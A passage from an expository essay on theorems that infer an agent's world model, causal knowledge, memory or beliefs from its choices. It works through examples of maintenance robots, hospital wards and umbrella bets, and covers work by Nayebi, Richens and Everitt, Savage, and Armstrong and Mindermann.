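For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the error is at most 0.05. With only one lottery, at λ = ½, the bound is 0.5, which is useless, as in the earlier case of even-odds bets. The bound also allows fairly bad models, since with ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.02, the typical error could still be as large as 0.2. Errors of that size can occur at low failure rates, so this isn't just a loose proof. A robot that estimates a probability of 0.6 as 0.4 chooses wrongly only when λ is between those values, and even then it loses little, because the two options are nearly equally good. If the lotteries are finely spaced, its average failure rate is about 0.03.

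This procedure works for one test and one history at a time and assumes nothing about how the environment develops. It therefore applies widely, but it produces separate predictions rather than a model that one could run forward. To get such a model, Nayebi assumes that some core set of d tests determines everything else, in the sense that each action and observation changes their chances by a fixed linear rule. An observer who estimates the chances after d suitable histories can then solve for these rules. With ten core tests, five actions, 20 possible observations and ten lotteries per test, this takes about 100,000 bets. The observer must also put the agent through the chosen histories repeatedly, so Nayebi suggests the method for restricted settings that someone can reset.

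### What the agent has to remember

An agent that can't see the whole state has to rely on its memory, and bets can show which histories that memory must distinguish. Suppose the robot's camera shows the same image of a faulty machine after two different histories. In one, an engineer recently walked behind the machine, and a repair now has a 0.75 chance of working. In the other, nobody did, and the chance is 0.25.

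If the robot's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet on the repair working with the same probability, q, after both. It makes the wrong bet with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, which average ½ for every q. A wrong bet wins with probability 0.25 instead of the best possible 0.75, a shortfall of two thirds. So the robot's average failure rate over the two histories is at least ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, however it randomises.

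The general result covers a whole distribution of pairs of histories and tests. Let μ be the share of cases in which the memory treats the two histories alike although the test's chance is at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. Then

average failure rate ≥ μ × c/2, with c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) as before

For γ = 0.25 and μ = 0.3, the average failure rate is at least 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.1. Conversely, for the same γ, an agent with an average failure rate of 0.02 can confuse such histories in at most 6% of cases.

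This is essentially Wentworth's argument about the software that stores a weather forecast, without the requirement that the agent be perfect. A memory that stored everything would still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also allows the robot to forget differences that never change which bet is better. At even odds, it can treat chances of 0.6 and 0.9 alike without doing worse, though a lottery with λ = 0.75 would reveal that it doesn't distinguish them.

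Nayebi draws more ambitious conclusions from the same inequality. If the world switches between regimes that reverse the right bet, such as a day shift with engineers and a night shift without, the agent's memory must track the regime. Nayebi likens such persistent variables to functional building blocks of emotion, but makes no claim about experience. The inequality requires much less than that, since a single bit recording whether it is night would satisfy it. Nayebi also proves that if two agents approach perfection on the same bets, and neither remembers more than the confident bets require, their memories encode the same distinctions and differ only in how they label them.

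A further corollary concerns tests that fall into separate blocks, such as tests about machines and tests about doors. Nayebi describes it as selecting for "informational modularity", but it establishes only that the memory must preserve the relevant distinctions within every block, which it could do without storing the blocks separately. The guarantee is also weaker for blocks that are rarely tested. If only 5% of the tests are about doors, the robot could have an average failure rate of 0.02 and still confuse every pair of histories that matters for doors.

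### Competence in some places only

Lu and colleagues argue that this sort of unevenness is inevitable and that looking for a single failure rate is a mistake. They prove that an imperfect agent without memory eventually exceeds any failure rate below one, by taking a goal at which the agent does slightly worse than the best policy and repeating it. If the robot has 90% of the best possible chance of finishing one job and returning to its starting point, it has about 48% of the best possible chance of doing so seven times in a row.

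The argument assumes that the agent pursues the long goal exactly as it pursues the short one, but a policy that takes the goal as an input doesn't have to. More seriously, agents without memory can fail even at short goals. Suppose the goal is to light the green lamp and then the red one. Since lighting a lamp doesn't change the state, a robot without memory that starts with green will keep lighting the green lamp forever. Its failure rate is one on a goal of depth two. The original theorem required a bound on the failure rate only up to some fixed depth, and this result doesn't rule that out. Still, the practical point that small errors compound seems right.

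Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent one transition at a time. Each transition has its own family of diagnostic goals, and the agent needs to do well only on the family for the transition being certified. The original proof recovered each entry of the table separately, so recovering a few entries does not require recovering the rest.

The agent again chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, for every r from 0 to m − 1. Given an assumed failure rate δ, each choice limits p:

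- if the agent chooses r, then p ≤ (r + 1)/(m + 1 − δ(m − r));
- if it chooses r + 1, then p ≥ (r + 1)(1 − δ)/(m + 1 − (r + 1)δ).

The observer combines all the limits into one interval and certifies the transition if the true p lies inside it. For the older machine, with ten trials and δ = 0.1, a perfect robot's choices give an interval from 0.252 to 0.388, which contains 0.3, so the transition passes. The estimate is 0.318, as before, and Lu and colleagues' error bound guarantees that it is within about 0.083 of the true p. For a robot that believes repairs work half the time, the lower limit would be 0.429, which is above 0.3, so the transition would fail.

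The observer has to know the true p, or have a good estimate of it, before starting. But an observer who knows p can subtract it from p̂ and doesn't need a bound on the difference. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and present the method as an audit of the agent, for use where a simulator or logged data can supply the true probabilities. They hope to find a version that relies on behaviour alone. The audit is also rather narrow because it checks only the first action, so a robot that lit the right lamp and then switched itself off would pass.

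An observer who doesn't know the true probabilities can easily misjudge an agent, because a robot that consistently bets badly in one building may bet exactly as a good robot would in another. Lu and colleagues show that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, any model under which its behaviour would look competent must be wrong about at least one transition. They concede that when a transition fails the check, the observer can't tell whether the agent's model or its planning is wrong.

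A test of the method used a maze with 625 states and agents that plan with an explicit but incomplete model. When a key and a door were at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at uncertified ones. This is to be expected, because the check selects transitions where the model is accurate and the agent plans with that model. The result still illustrates why an average over the whole maze would be a poor guide to whether the agent can open the door.

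Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, restrict the model differently, to actions that the agent can use successfully in a given state, which they call *affordances*. Picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block, but not when the block is across the room. If an agent is good at goals built from its affordances, an observer can recover the transition probabilities for those actions, but not the rest of the table.

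There are good reasons for an agent to have only a partial model. If one particular sequence of six actions solves a task, and there are 20 actions to choose from, random search takes 64 million attempts on average. With five relevant actions, it takes about 16,000. In a simulated block-moving task, Khetarpal and colleagues used a language model to predict the results of actions. The search reached a reward after 2.75 simulations on average when it considered only the affordances, but found none within its limit of four when it considered everything. However, that experiment is about efficient planning and doesn't test whether one can recover a model from an agent's choices.

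Their theorem also allows occasional lapses. The agent's chance of success must be within ζ of the best possible chance in absolute terms, but on any given goal it breaks this limit with probability v. The observer picks the switch point that fits as many of the agent's choices as possible. With ζ = 0.1, v = 0.05 and 1,000 trials, the chance of an error above about 0.03 is less than one in a thousand.

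That figure depends on the blunders being independent, which is the weakest part of the theorem. A robot that takes p to be 0.35 instead of 0.3 gets nearly fifty neighbouring thresholds wrong in a row, which would almost never happen if the mistakes were independent. The theorem therefore covers a robot that sometimes presses the wrong button by accident, but not one that is wrong about how often repairs work.

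### A success rate is not a failure rate

All these results, whether they use the worst case or an average, compare the agent with the best possible policy, but published scores for AI systems usually don't. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of how far AI can automate remote work. Its score is the share of freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name scored 41.3% at high effort.

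The model's score of 41.3% means a failure rate of 58.7% only if some policy could succeed at every project. If the best attainable score were 50%, the model would fall short of it by about 17%, and if it were 41.3%, the model would be doing as well as possible. Human professionals did the work, which suggests that the best attainable score is high. But the model should be compared with the best policy that has the same tools and information, and nobody knows what that policy would score.

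Even a known best score wouldn't determine the worst-case failure rate. A model that always succeeds at 41.3% of the projects and never at the others gets the same total as one with a 41.3% chance at each. If every project is achievable, the worst-case failure rate is 1 for the first model and 0.587 for the second.

A high success rate is more informative. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so an agent that succeeds at a goal 95% of the time has a failure rate of at most 5% on that goal. But no agent can succeed that often at the most revealing diagnostic goals. At k = 3, for example, a robot that knows the older machine perfectly lights the green lamp and still fails 35% of the time.

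## Does success under changed conditions require causal knowledge?

All these results vary the agent's goals and keep its environment the same. Real agents also face environments that change, and a policy that works well in one can fail badly in another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat that someone has rewired to control an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat still turns on the device it controls, which now makes the room colder. An agent that held the right temperature through every such rewiring would have to keep track of how its output affects the temperature.

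Richens and Everitt (2024) formalized this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, a year before the theorem about goals appeared. They prove that if an agent decides well under a large enough family of changes to its environment, an observer can compute an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions.

### A ward where nobody is in pain

Suppose half the patients on a hospital ward are in pain. Of those patients, 80% can't sleep, and of the others, 20% can't. Assume that nothing else affects both pain and sleep. These figures fit equally well with pain keeping people awake and with lack of sleep causing pain. A *causal graph*, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, would show which explanation is right.

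An *intervention* overrides whatever normally determines a variable and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. For example, every patient on a second ward has a nerve block that removes all pain. If pain causes sleeplessness, only 20% of these patients will be sleepless. If sleeplessness causes pain, the figure will still be 50%, because the block doesn't affect sleep.

A doctor has to decide whether to give a patient a sleeping pill, without examining the patient. Giving the pill scores 2 points if the patient would otherwise be sleepless and loses 1 point for grogginess if not. Withholding it scores 0. The pill is the better choice when the chance of sleeplessness is above one third.

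| Ward | If pain causes sleeplessness | If sleeplessness causes pain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5, give the pill | 0.5, give the pill |
| Nerve blocks for everyone | 0.2, withhold it | 0.5, give the pill |
| Everyone in pain after surgery | 0.8, give the pill | 0.5, give the pill |
| Building works keep everyone awake | 1, give the pill | 1, give the pill |

The doctor needs to know which way the causation runs to decide well on the ward with nerve blocks, but not on the ordinary ward.

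A *counterfactual* question is about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. One patient had a nerve block and slept well. Would she have slept without it? If sleeplessness causes pain, she would have, because the block has no effect on sleep. If pain causes sleeplessness, we can't tell from the table, because she might have been in pain without the block, and only some patients in pain sleep.

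### Finding where the best decision changes

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph with extra nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. The agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some of the variables, and the decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. In the example, the utility of giving the pill depends on whether the patient would otherwise be sleepless, which the decision does not affect.

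The changes, or *shifts*, are interventions that replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as fixing it, moving it by a set amount, or swapping yes and no. A shift can also hide some of the agent's usual observations, and chance may decide which of several shifts occurs. The agent knows which shift or mixture applies, but it can't practise under the new conditions. Its *regret* is the difference between its expected utility and the best possible, whereas the failure rate δ is a proportion.

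The observer knows the utility function and the list of variables, but not the graph or the probabilities. Suppose it wants to find x, the chance that a patient with a nerve block is sleepless. It asks the doctor what she would do if everyone had a nerve block, and she withholds the pill. It then picks an intervention that makes the opposite decision best, such as the building works, and mixes the two. With probability q everyone gets a nerve block, and otherwise the building works keep everyone awake. The chance of sleeplessness under this mixture is

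qx + (1 − q)

A perfect doctor gives the pill when q is small and withholds it when q is large. She switches where the chance equals one third, and at that point x = 1 − 2/(3q). If she switches at q = 0.833, then x = 0.2. The building works serve the same purpose as the adjustable lotteries in Nayebi's procedure, because the observer knows exactly what the pill is worth to a patient who is certain to be awake.

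The observer then repeats the test for patients in pain. The doctor normally gives these patients the pill, so this time the observer mixes in an intervention that makes everyone sleep. The doctor changes her decision at q = 0.417, which implies that patients in pain have a 0.8 chance of being sleepless. The chance was 0.2 for patients without pain, so pain must cause sleeplessness. If sleeplessness caused pain instead, both chances would have been 0.5.

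The proof starts at the utility and works back through its causes. Once the observer knows how sleeplessness depends on pain, it can find out how common pain is. A mixture involving the ordinary ward shows that 50% of its patients are sleepless. Given the chances of 0.8 and 0.2, half of them must be in pain. The observer could then look for the causes of pain.

For a perfect agent, this reveals the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility, including those the agent never observes. However, the observer learns nothing about variables that are irrelevant to the decision. Suppose a doctor only hands out sleeping pills and never observes pain. If sleeplessness caused pain, her choices wouldn't reveal it, because she would have no use for that fact.

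If the doctor is imperfect, the recovered model is approximate. With a regret of 0.1, she may choose either way whenever the pill's expected worth is within 0.1 of zero. She could switch anywhere between q = 0.79 and q = 0.875, so the estimate of x could be anything from 0.16 to 0.24. With errors this large, an observer can't distinguish a chance of 0.20 from one of 0.23, so weak causal links can be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret under every such shift.

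### How much the theorem assumes

The observer's inference depends heavily on knowing the utility. If it believed that the pill was worth only 1 point to a sleepless patient, it would expect the doctor to switch at a chance of one half instead of one third. It would then conclude from the same choices that x = 0.4. Inferring the agent's goals and its model together is a harder problem.

The agent must also know which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this requirement barely limits their result, because an agent that copes without the information could ignore it. This is true only if the agent copes immediately. A doctor who spends her first week on the new ward counting how many patients sleep can make good decisions afterwards even if she knew nothing about causes when she arrived. The theorem covers what an agent must know if it gets no chance to learn on the spot. For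 agents that learn from new data, Richens and Everitt conclude only that the old and new data together must determine the causal model.

Another demanding condition is that the shifts must cover every variable that matters, including hidden ones, in all sorts of mixtures. Nobody tests doctors or AI systems this thoroughly. Richens and Everitt expect that agents which cope with fewer shifts still have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove it. Suppose a doctor has noticed that only 20% of painless patients are sleepless, and assumes the same will be true on the ward with nerve blocks. This assumption leads her to the right decision there if pain causes sleeplessness, but if sleeplessness causes pain, it leads her to withhold a pill she should give. An agent may therefore make good decisions under a few shifts by using a shortcut that happens to suit its environment.

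The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions involve coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of some quantity but not its average, when only the average affects the decision. These coincidences have probability zero if the environment's parameters are drawn from a smooth distribution, but engineered systems might contain them by design.

The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment excludes most robots, but it turned out to be less important, because Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a similar theorem without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their algorithm requires the optimal policy under each shift, and they demonstrate it in single-agent and multi-agent settings.

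In Richens and Everitt's proof, the observer can also ask unlimited questions and get exact answers. Their algorithm tries random values of q and records how often the agent switches sides. Levine poses a more realistic version as an open problem, in which each experiment produces a single action sampled from the policy of an agent with limited regret. The problem is to determine how many experiments it takes to find the graph and to find every probability to within a given error, and how that number grows with the agent's regret.

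One difficulty is that imperfect agents may be erratic near the switch. With a perfect doctor, ten rounds of halving the range of q locate the switch to within 0.001. A doctor with a regret of 0.1 may choose at random for every q between 0.79 and 0.875, and asking her more often would only give a better estimate of the odds of each choice. Another difficulty is the number of switches to find. The proof takes each variable in turn and fixes all the others in every combination of their values, which for 20 yes-or-no variables means more than ten million probabilities. Levine suggests starting with two variables, where one can compute exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour.

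### New goals against new environments

An agent that can reach any goal in a fixed environment may still lack the knowledge it needs when the environment changes. To show this, Richens and colleagues consider a state made up of two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within the same time step. Let X be pain and Y sleeplessness, and suppose that an agent's actions on one night influence both on the next. For some state and action, the transition table might contain these chances for the following night:

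| | Sleepless | Asleep |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Not in pain | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The transition table fits either direction of causation, as with the motor's heat and vibration described earlier. An agent can work out the best policy for every goal from the table alone, so it can perform perfectly without knowing that direction. An observer would not learn the direction either, however many goals they watched the agent pursue. On the ward with nerve blocks, this agent would not know whether to expect 20% or 50% of the patients to be sleepless.

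A causal model, by contrast, is enough for both new environments and new goals. If an agent decides well under all shifts while pursuing one goal, an observer can use the recovered model to plan for other goals, as long as those goals depend only on variables that mattered to the original one. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. They suggest ranking agents by the causal knowledge their abilities require, in a scheme modelled on Pearl's three levels.

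In practice the difference may be smaller than this suggests. If the agent could give nerve blocks itself, and they affected nothing but pain, the transition table would have to include the results. The chance of sleeplessness after a nerve block would be 0.2 if pain causes sleeplessness and 0.5 if sleeplessness causes pain. Shorter time steps can also help, because if pain at ten o'clock disturbs sleep at eleven, a table with hourly steps shows that sleep depends on earlier pain. An agent that only pursues goals can therefore remain ignorant of influences that act within one time step and that its actions can't separate. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge such an agent needs.

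### Effects of actions, but not counterfactuals

Nayebi proves two corollaries about the causal content of a recovered transition table, one of which concerns the effects of the agent's actions. If each transition probability is within ε of the chance that would result from forcing the agent to take that action, then the recovered table also gives the effects of actions, with an average error at most ε larger than before. The proof adds the two errors, so the causal content comes from the assumption and not from the agent's success. In the technicians' logs described earlier, where repairs succeeded nine times in ten because nobody attempted the hard ones, ε would be at least 0.3.

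The other corollary is that even a perfect transition table is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Nayebi's proof uses two tiny models, which can be read as describing a medical treatment. Let A be 1 if a patient gets the treatment and 0 if not. Let U stand for everything else about the patient, and be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The next state is 1 if the patient recovers. In one model the next state equals U, and in the other it equals A xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of A and U is 1.

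| Model | Patient | Untreated (A = 0) | Treated (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state = U | U = 0 | Stays ill | Stays ill |
| Next state = U | U = 1 | Recovers | Recovers |
| Next state = A xor U | U = 0 | Stays ill | Recovers |
| Next state = A xor U | U = 1 | Recovers | Stays ill |

In both models, half of treated patients recover, and so do half of untreated patients. The transition tables are identical, so the same policies are best for every goal. But the models differ on what the treatment would have done for an untreated patient who recovered, who must have U = 1. If the next state equals U, this patient would also have recovered with the treatment, which makes no difference to anyone. If the next state equals A xor U, the treatment would have kept this patient ill, because it cures half the patients and harms the other half.

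Longer goals or a better agent wouldn't help the observer here, because knowing which model is true would never improve the agent's choices. The exception is an environment without randomness, where the table gives the definite result of every action in every state, so it also shows what a different action would have done.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Richens and Everitt's observer sees what the agent does under every shift. An observer who has watched an agent in only one environment has much less information for predicting what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much this observer can predict. They assume that the agent acts on some causal model, picks whatever that model rates best, and is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the results of each decision are correct in the observed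 environment. The observer has data on the results of every decision there.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, all recover with treatment A and half recover with treatment B. The AI must then choose between A and B for people who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at that level.

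The data show outcomes at this blood pressure only for the 40% of patients who had it anyway, so how the other 60% would respond to it is unknown. A grounded AI could therefore believe that A will cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and B anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the data equally well. In one, A cures 80% of patients on the second drug and B cures 20%. In the other, A cures 40% and B cures 80%.

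Their main theorem generalises this comparison. The observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best case is worse than some alternative's worst case. In the example, this would happen if more than two thirds of patients had the relevant blood pressure naturally and the recovery rates among them were unchanged. With a share of 90%, treatment A would cure at least 90% of patients and B at most 55%, so the AI would be sure to choose A. The agent's behaviour is therefore a better guide to its choices under new conditions when those conditions were already common in the old environment. Watching the agent in several environments further narrows the range between each decision's best and worst cases.

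If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule anything out. Knowing the new distribution of blood pressure can help, but not always. In Bellot and colleagues' example of an older group of patients, 90% of whom have the relevant blood pressure, the bounds still allow the AI to prefer either treatment.

These are limits on what an observer can guarantee when allowing for any model that fits the data, however contrived. A sensible guess about how blood pressure works might still predict the AI's choice quite well. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing part of the causal structure, such as which variables share no hidden causes, can tighten the bounds.

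Beliefs about counterfactuals are even harder to infer. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Whatever the AI does, it could believe that group membership makes no difference to the patient's outcome, or that it makes a large one. The observer therefore can't establish from behaviour alone that the AI considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them nearly fair. Beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to bound. A grounded AI in Nayebi's example could believe that the treatment harms nobody or that it harms half the patients, but not that it harms more than half.

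Partly relaxing the assumptions widens the ranges moderately. In the blood-pressure example, with the assumptions in place, the AI's estimate of A's advantage over B could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. If its beliefs about the original environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total probability, the range becomes roughly −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI's goal merely resembles recovery but is met in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to recovery, the range is −1 to 1, and the AI's past behaviour does not help predict its choice.

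## Does the recovered model describe the agent's beliefs or the world itself?

Bellot and colleagues had to assume that the agent's beliefs were correct in the environment where the observer had watched it. The recovery theorems don't need this assumption because they apply to an agent that succeeds at reaching its goals. Whatever that agent believes, the probabilities an observer computes from its choices match the real ones within some error. *Representation theorems*, an older family of results in decision theory, assume instead that an agent's preferences are consistent, and derive beliefs and desires that would explain them. Those beliefs can be completely wrong about the world. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse because in both, an observer offers the agent choices and notes where it switches from one option to the other.

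### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known representation theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It is about *acts*, each of which gives some outcome in every possible state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, gives a pleasant walk if it is dry and a miserable one if it rains. The agent doesn't know the state and can't affect it. Savage's axioms restrict only how the agent ranks acts. The main ones are:

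- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences never go round in a circle.
- When it compares two acts, it ignores any states in which they have the same outcome. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it does so in every state that matters to it.
- Which of two events it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates the sure-thing principle with a race between horses A, B and C. Someone who would rather have $100 if A wins than $100 if B wins must also prefer $100 if A or C wins to $100 if B or C wins. Both of the later bets pay $100 if C wins, so C shouldn't affect the choice.

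With a few more technical axioms, Savage proved that there is exactly one set of probabilities P, and a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero point and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of

U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s))

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s, and the sum runs over all states.

The probabilities come from choices between bets. Suppose a walker would rather bet on rain than on three coin tosses all landing heads, but would rather bet on two tosses both landing heads than on rain, with the same prize for each bet. If she treats all sequences of tosses as equally likely, her probability of rain is between 1/8 and 1/4. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and she can compare rain with a bet on any number of them, which narrows the range to a width of about a thousandth. The coin tosses provide the scale that was missing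 for agents that look one step ahead, which is why Savage can get exact probabilities from one-step choices.

People don't always satisfy the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes an example by the economist Maurice Allais with 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. But if we remove the $2,400 on those 66 tickets from both options, many of the same people prefer the gamble. Together, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. According to Pawitan and Lee, Savage corrected his own reaction to the example because he regarded the axioms as a standard for how people should choose.

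Even an agent that meets this standard perfectly may know nothing about its surroundings. A person in a desert who believes every morning that there is a 90% chance of rain can satisfy every axiom by carrying an umbrella and betting accordingly. Levine gives the more dangerous example of a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as its destination. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, which would be the right action if the map were accurate.

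Savage's theorem establishes that the agent chooses *as if* the probabilities were its beliefs, but they may not be its real beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that someone's preferences could satisfy the axioms and still be quite disconnected from what they believe and want.

### Beliefs about causes

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove a similar theorem for causal beliefs. Their decision maker ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if inflation is high, set the interest rate to 5%". Suppose that in some fully specified situation, a central banker is indifferent between setting the interest rate to 5% and setting it to 5% while also forcing unemployment to 6%. The natural explanation is that she expects a rate of 5% to bring unemployment to 6%, so the extra intervention would change nothing.

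Halpern and Piermont use indifference of this kind to work out the equations the decision maker seems to have in mind. One of their five axioms is a general consistency condition. The others require the indifferences to fit together as they would in a causal model. For example, setting variables to the values they already have must change nothing else, and influence can't run in a circle. They prove that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some causal model, with probabilities for the outside factors and a utility function, explains all the preferences. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, had already derived a causal graph from preferences, but not the equations.

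The causal model may not be unique. If the banker doesn't care about unemployment, she will be indifferent between forcing it to 6%, 7% or any other figure, so her preferences don't show how she expects the interest rate to affect it. Halpern and Piermont prove that the model is unique exactly when there are no such ambiguities. Their theorem also covers only single decisions, not plans with several steps.

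This banker's choices reveal a causal model, as do those of the doctor in Richens and Everitt's example. But the doctor has to make nearly the best decision on every ward, which she can't do if she is wrong about whether pain causes sleeplessness. The banker can satisfy all five axioms while being wrong about what causes what throughout the economy.

### A robot that tosses a coin

Richens and colleagues use a random policy to illustrate how little a representation may show. Suppose the maintenance robot chooses between repairing and fetching by tossing a coin, whatever the state. The robot has learned nothing, and its builder needn't have known what a machine is. Yet an observer could explain every choice it makes by saying that it wants the machine to run, believes both actions are equally likely to achieve this, and breaks the tie at random.

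This criticism is somewhat unfair to Savage, because his theorem needs a ranking of all acts, including ones nobody could perform. The encyclopedia's example is an act that leads to a miserable wet walk even if it doesn't rain. A policy shows at most which available action ranks first. To apply the theorem to the robot, the observer has to make up the rest of the ranking, and the beliefs the observer derives will partly reflect those additions.

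The recovery theorems exclude the robot for the simpler reason that it performs badly. A robot that tosses a coin fails too often for Cifuentes's theorem to apply.

### Success by the agent's own model

Richens and colleagues also describe a version of their theorem that does recover beliefs. It changes only the condition on the agent. Let M be the agent's own model of the environment, and let P_M be the probabilities according to that model. The new condition is

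P_M(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest chance any policy has of achieving ψ, according to M)

The agent now has to do well by its own estimate rather than in the world. The rest of the proof is unchanged because it never relies on the probabilities being those of the real world. The same algorithm therefore returns the transition probabilities in M, with the same error bound.

Suppose the robot learned its job on the first machine, where repairs succeed 60% of the time, and someone then moves it to the older machine, where they succeed 30% of the time. The robot doesn't know that anything has changed. With ten trials, it first lights the green lamp at k = 6, so the observer's estimate is 0.6.

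All these choices are perfect according to the robot's own model, and the estimate is within about 0.155 of what the robot believes. But some of the choices are terrible in reality. At k = 5, the robot bets on more than five successes, which has a chance of about 0.05 on the older machine, when the other lamp would give it a 0.95 chance. An observer who wrongly assumed that the robot was competent would conclude that repairs on the older machine work 60% of the time. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the robot is competent, so whether the observer can read the estimate as describing the machine, or only the robot's beliefs about it, depends on what they can assume about the robot.

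The new assumption is weaker than Savage's in some ways, since the agent doesn't need to rank every act and can plan imperfectly (δ can be above zero). But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it amounts to assuming that the agent has a world model. We can therefore use this version to find out *what* an agent believes, but not as evidence that it has beliefs. The agent's model must also have the properties that the proof requires. For example, the robot has to believe that running machines sometimes break down.

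An observer can partly test the assumption. Suppose the robot's choices imply a 0.6 chance that a repair gets the machine running and a 0.9 chance that the machine stays faulty. These outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and no single model explains the choices unless the robot makes large mistakes. Passing such a test wouldn't prove much, though, because a robot that follows an arbitrary list of lamps would also pass if the list happened to be consistent.

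If an agent succeeds both in the world and by its own model, the same estimate is close to the real probability and to the one in its model, so its beliefs must be roughly true.

### When the goal is unknown

So far the observer has known what the agent is trying to do. Without this knowledge, even a consistent agent's behavior fits more than one set of beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

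| | Chance of rain | Loss from getting wet | Expected loss without an umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |

If carrying an umbrella costs 1, both take one, and if it costs 3, neither does. Varying the cost doesn't help the observer tell them apart, because both switch at exactly 2. The observer can work out the product of the probability and the loss from that threshold, but not either one separately.

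Savage avoids this problem by offering a prize that has nothing to do with getting wet. Ben, unlike Ana, would rather win $100 if it rains than if two coins both come up heads. This works only if $100 is worth as much to them on a rainy day as on a dry one. Suppose Ben cares half as much as Ana about everything that happens on rainy days, and a third more than she does about everything that happens on dry days. If a prize is worth 1 to Ana, a bet on rain is worth 0.4 × ½ = 0.2 to Ben, and a bet on dry weather is worth 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8. Ana also values these bets at 0.2 and 0.8, so the two make identical choices between all possible bets.

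*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) sets out the general form of this argument. If probabilities P explain an agent's choices, so will any other probabilities q that give every state some chance, provided that we multiply the utility of each outcome in state s by P(s)/q(s). Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. His axioms, which were meant to guarantee this, rule out only some kinds of dependence, and no further axiom about preferences between acts could rule out the rest. An observer could even attribute the same probabilities to everyone who satisfies the axioms, however differently they behave.

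Such cases are fairly realistic. Pawitan and Lee note that the value of money to a person can change with their health, which matters when inferring beliefs from insurance purchases. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that the probabilities aren't unique when utility depends on events, and turn to economic theory for a reason to choose one set. Baccelli also points out that choices in these cases reveal more about desires than about beliefs. Ana and Ben both prefer staying dry to getting wet, and the rescaling never changes how outcomes rank within a state.

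### Goals and rationality

Ana and Ben are at least rational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who wants to infer a person's goals without assuming that the person is rational. To make the problem otherwise as easy as possible, they let the observer know the environment and exactly what the person would do in every state. They describe the person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes, including false beliefs. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from the policy.

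Any reward function at all is compatible with the policy, because the planner could be one that ignores rewards and always produces the same behaviour. This is a trivial result, and the usual response to this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

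- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces this behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each state, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of the three absurd explanations is at most a few lines longer than the simplest possible explanation. A program that generates any correct explanation can also generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three.

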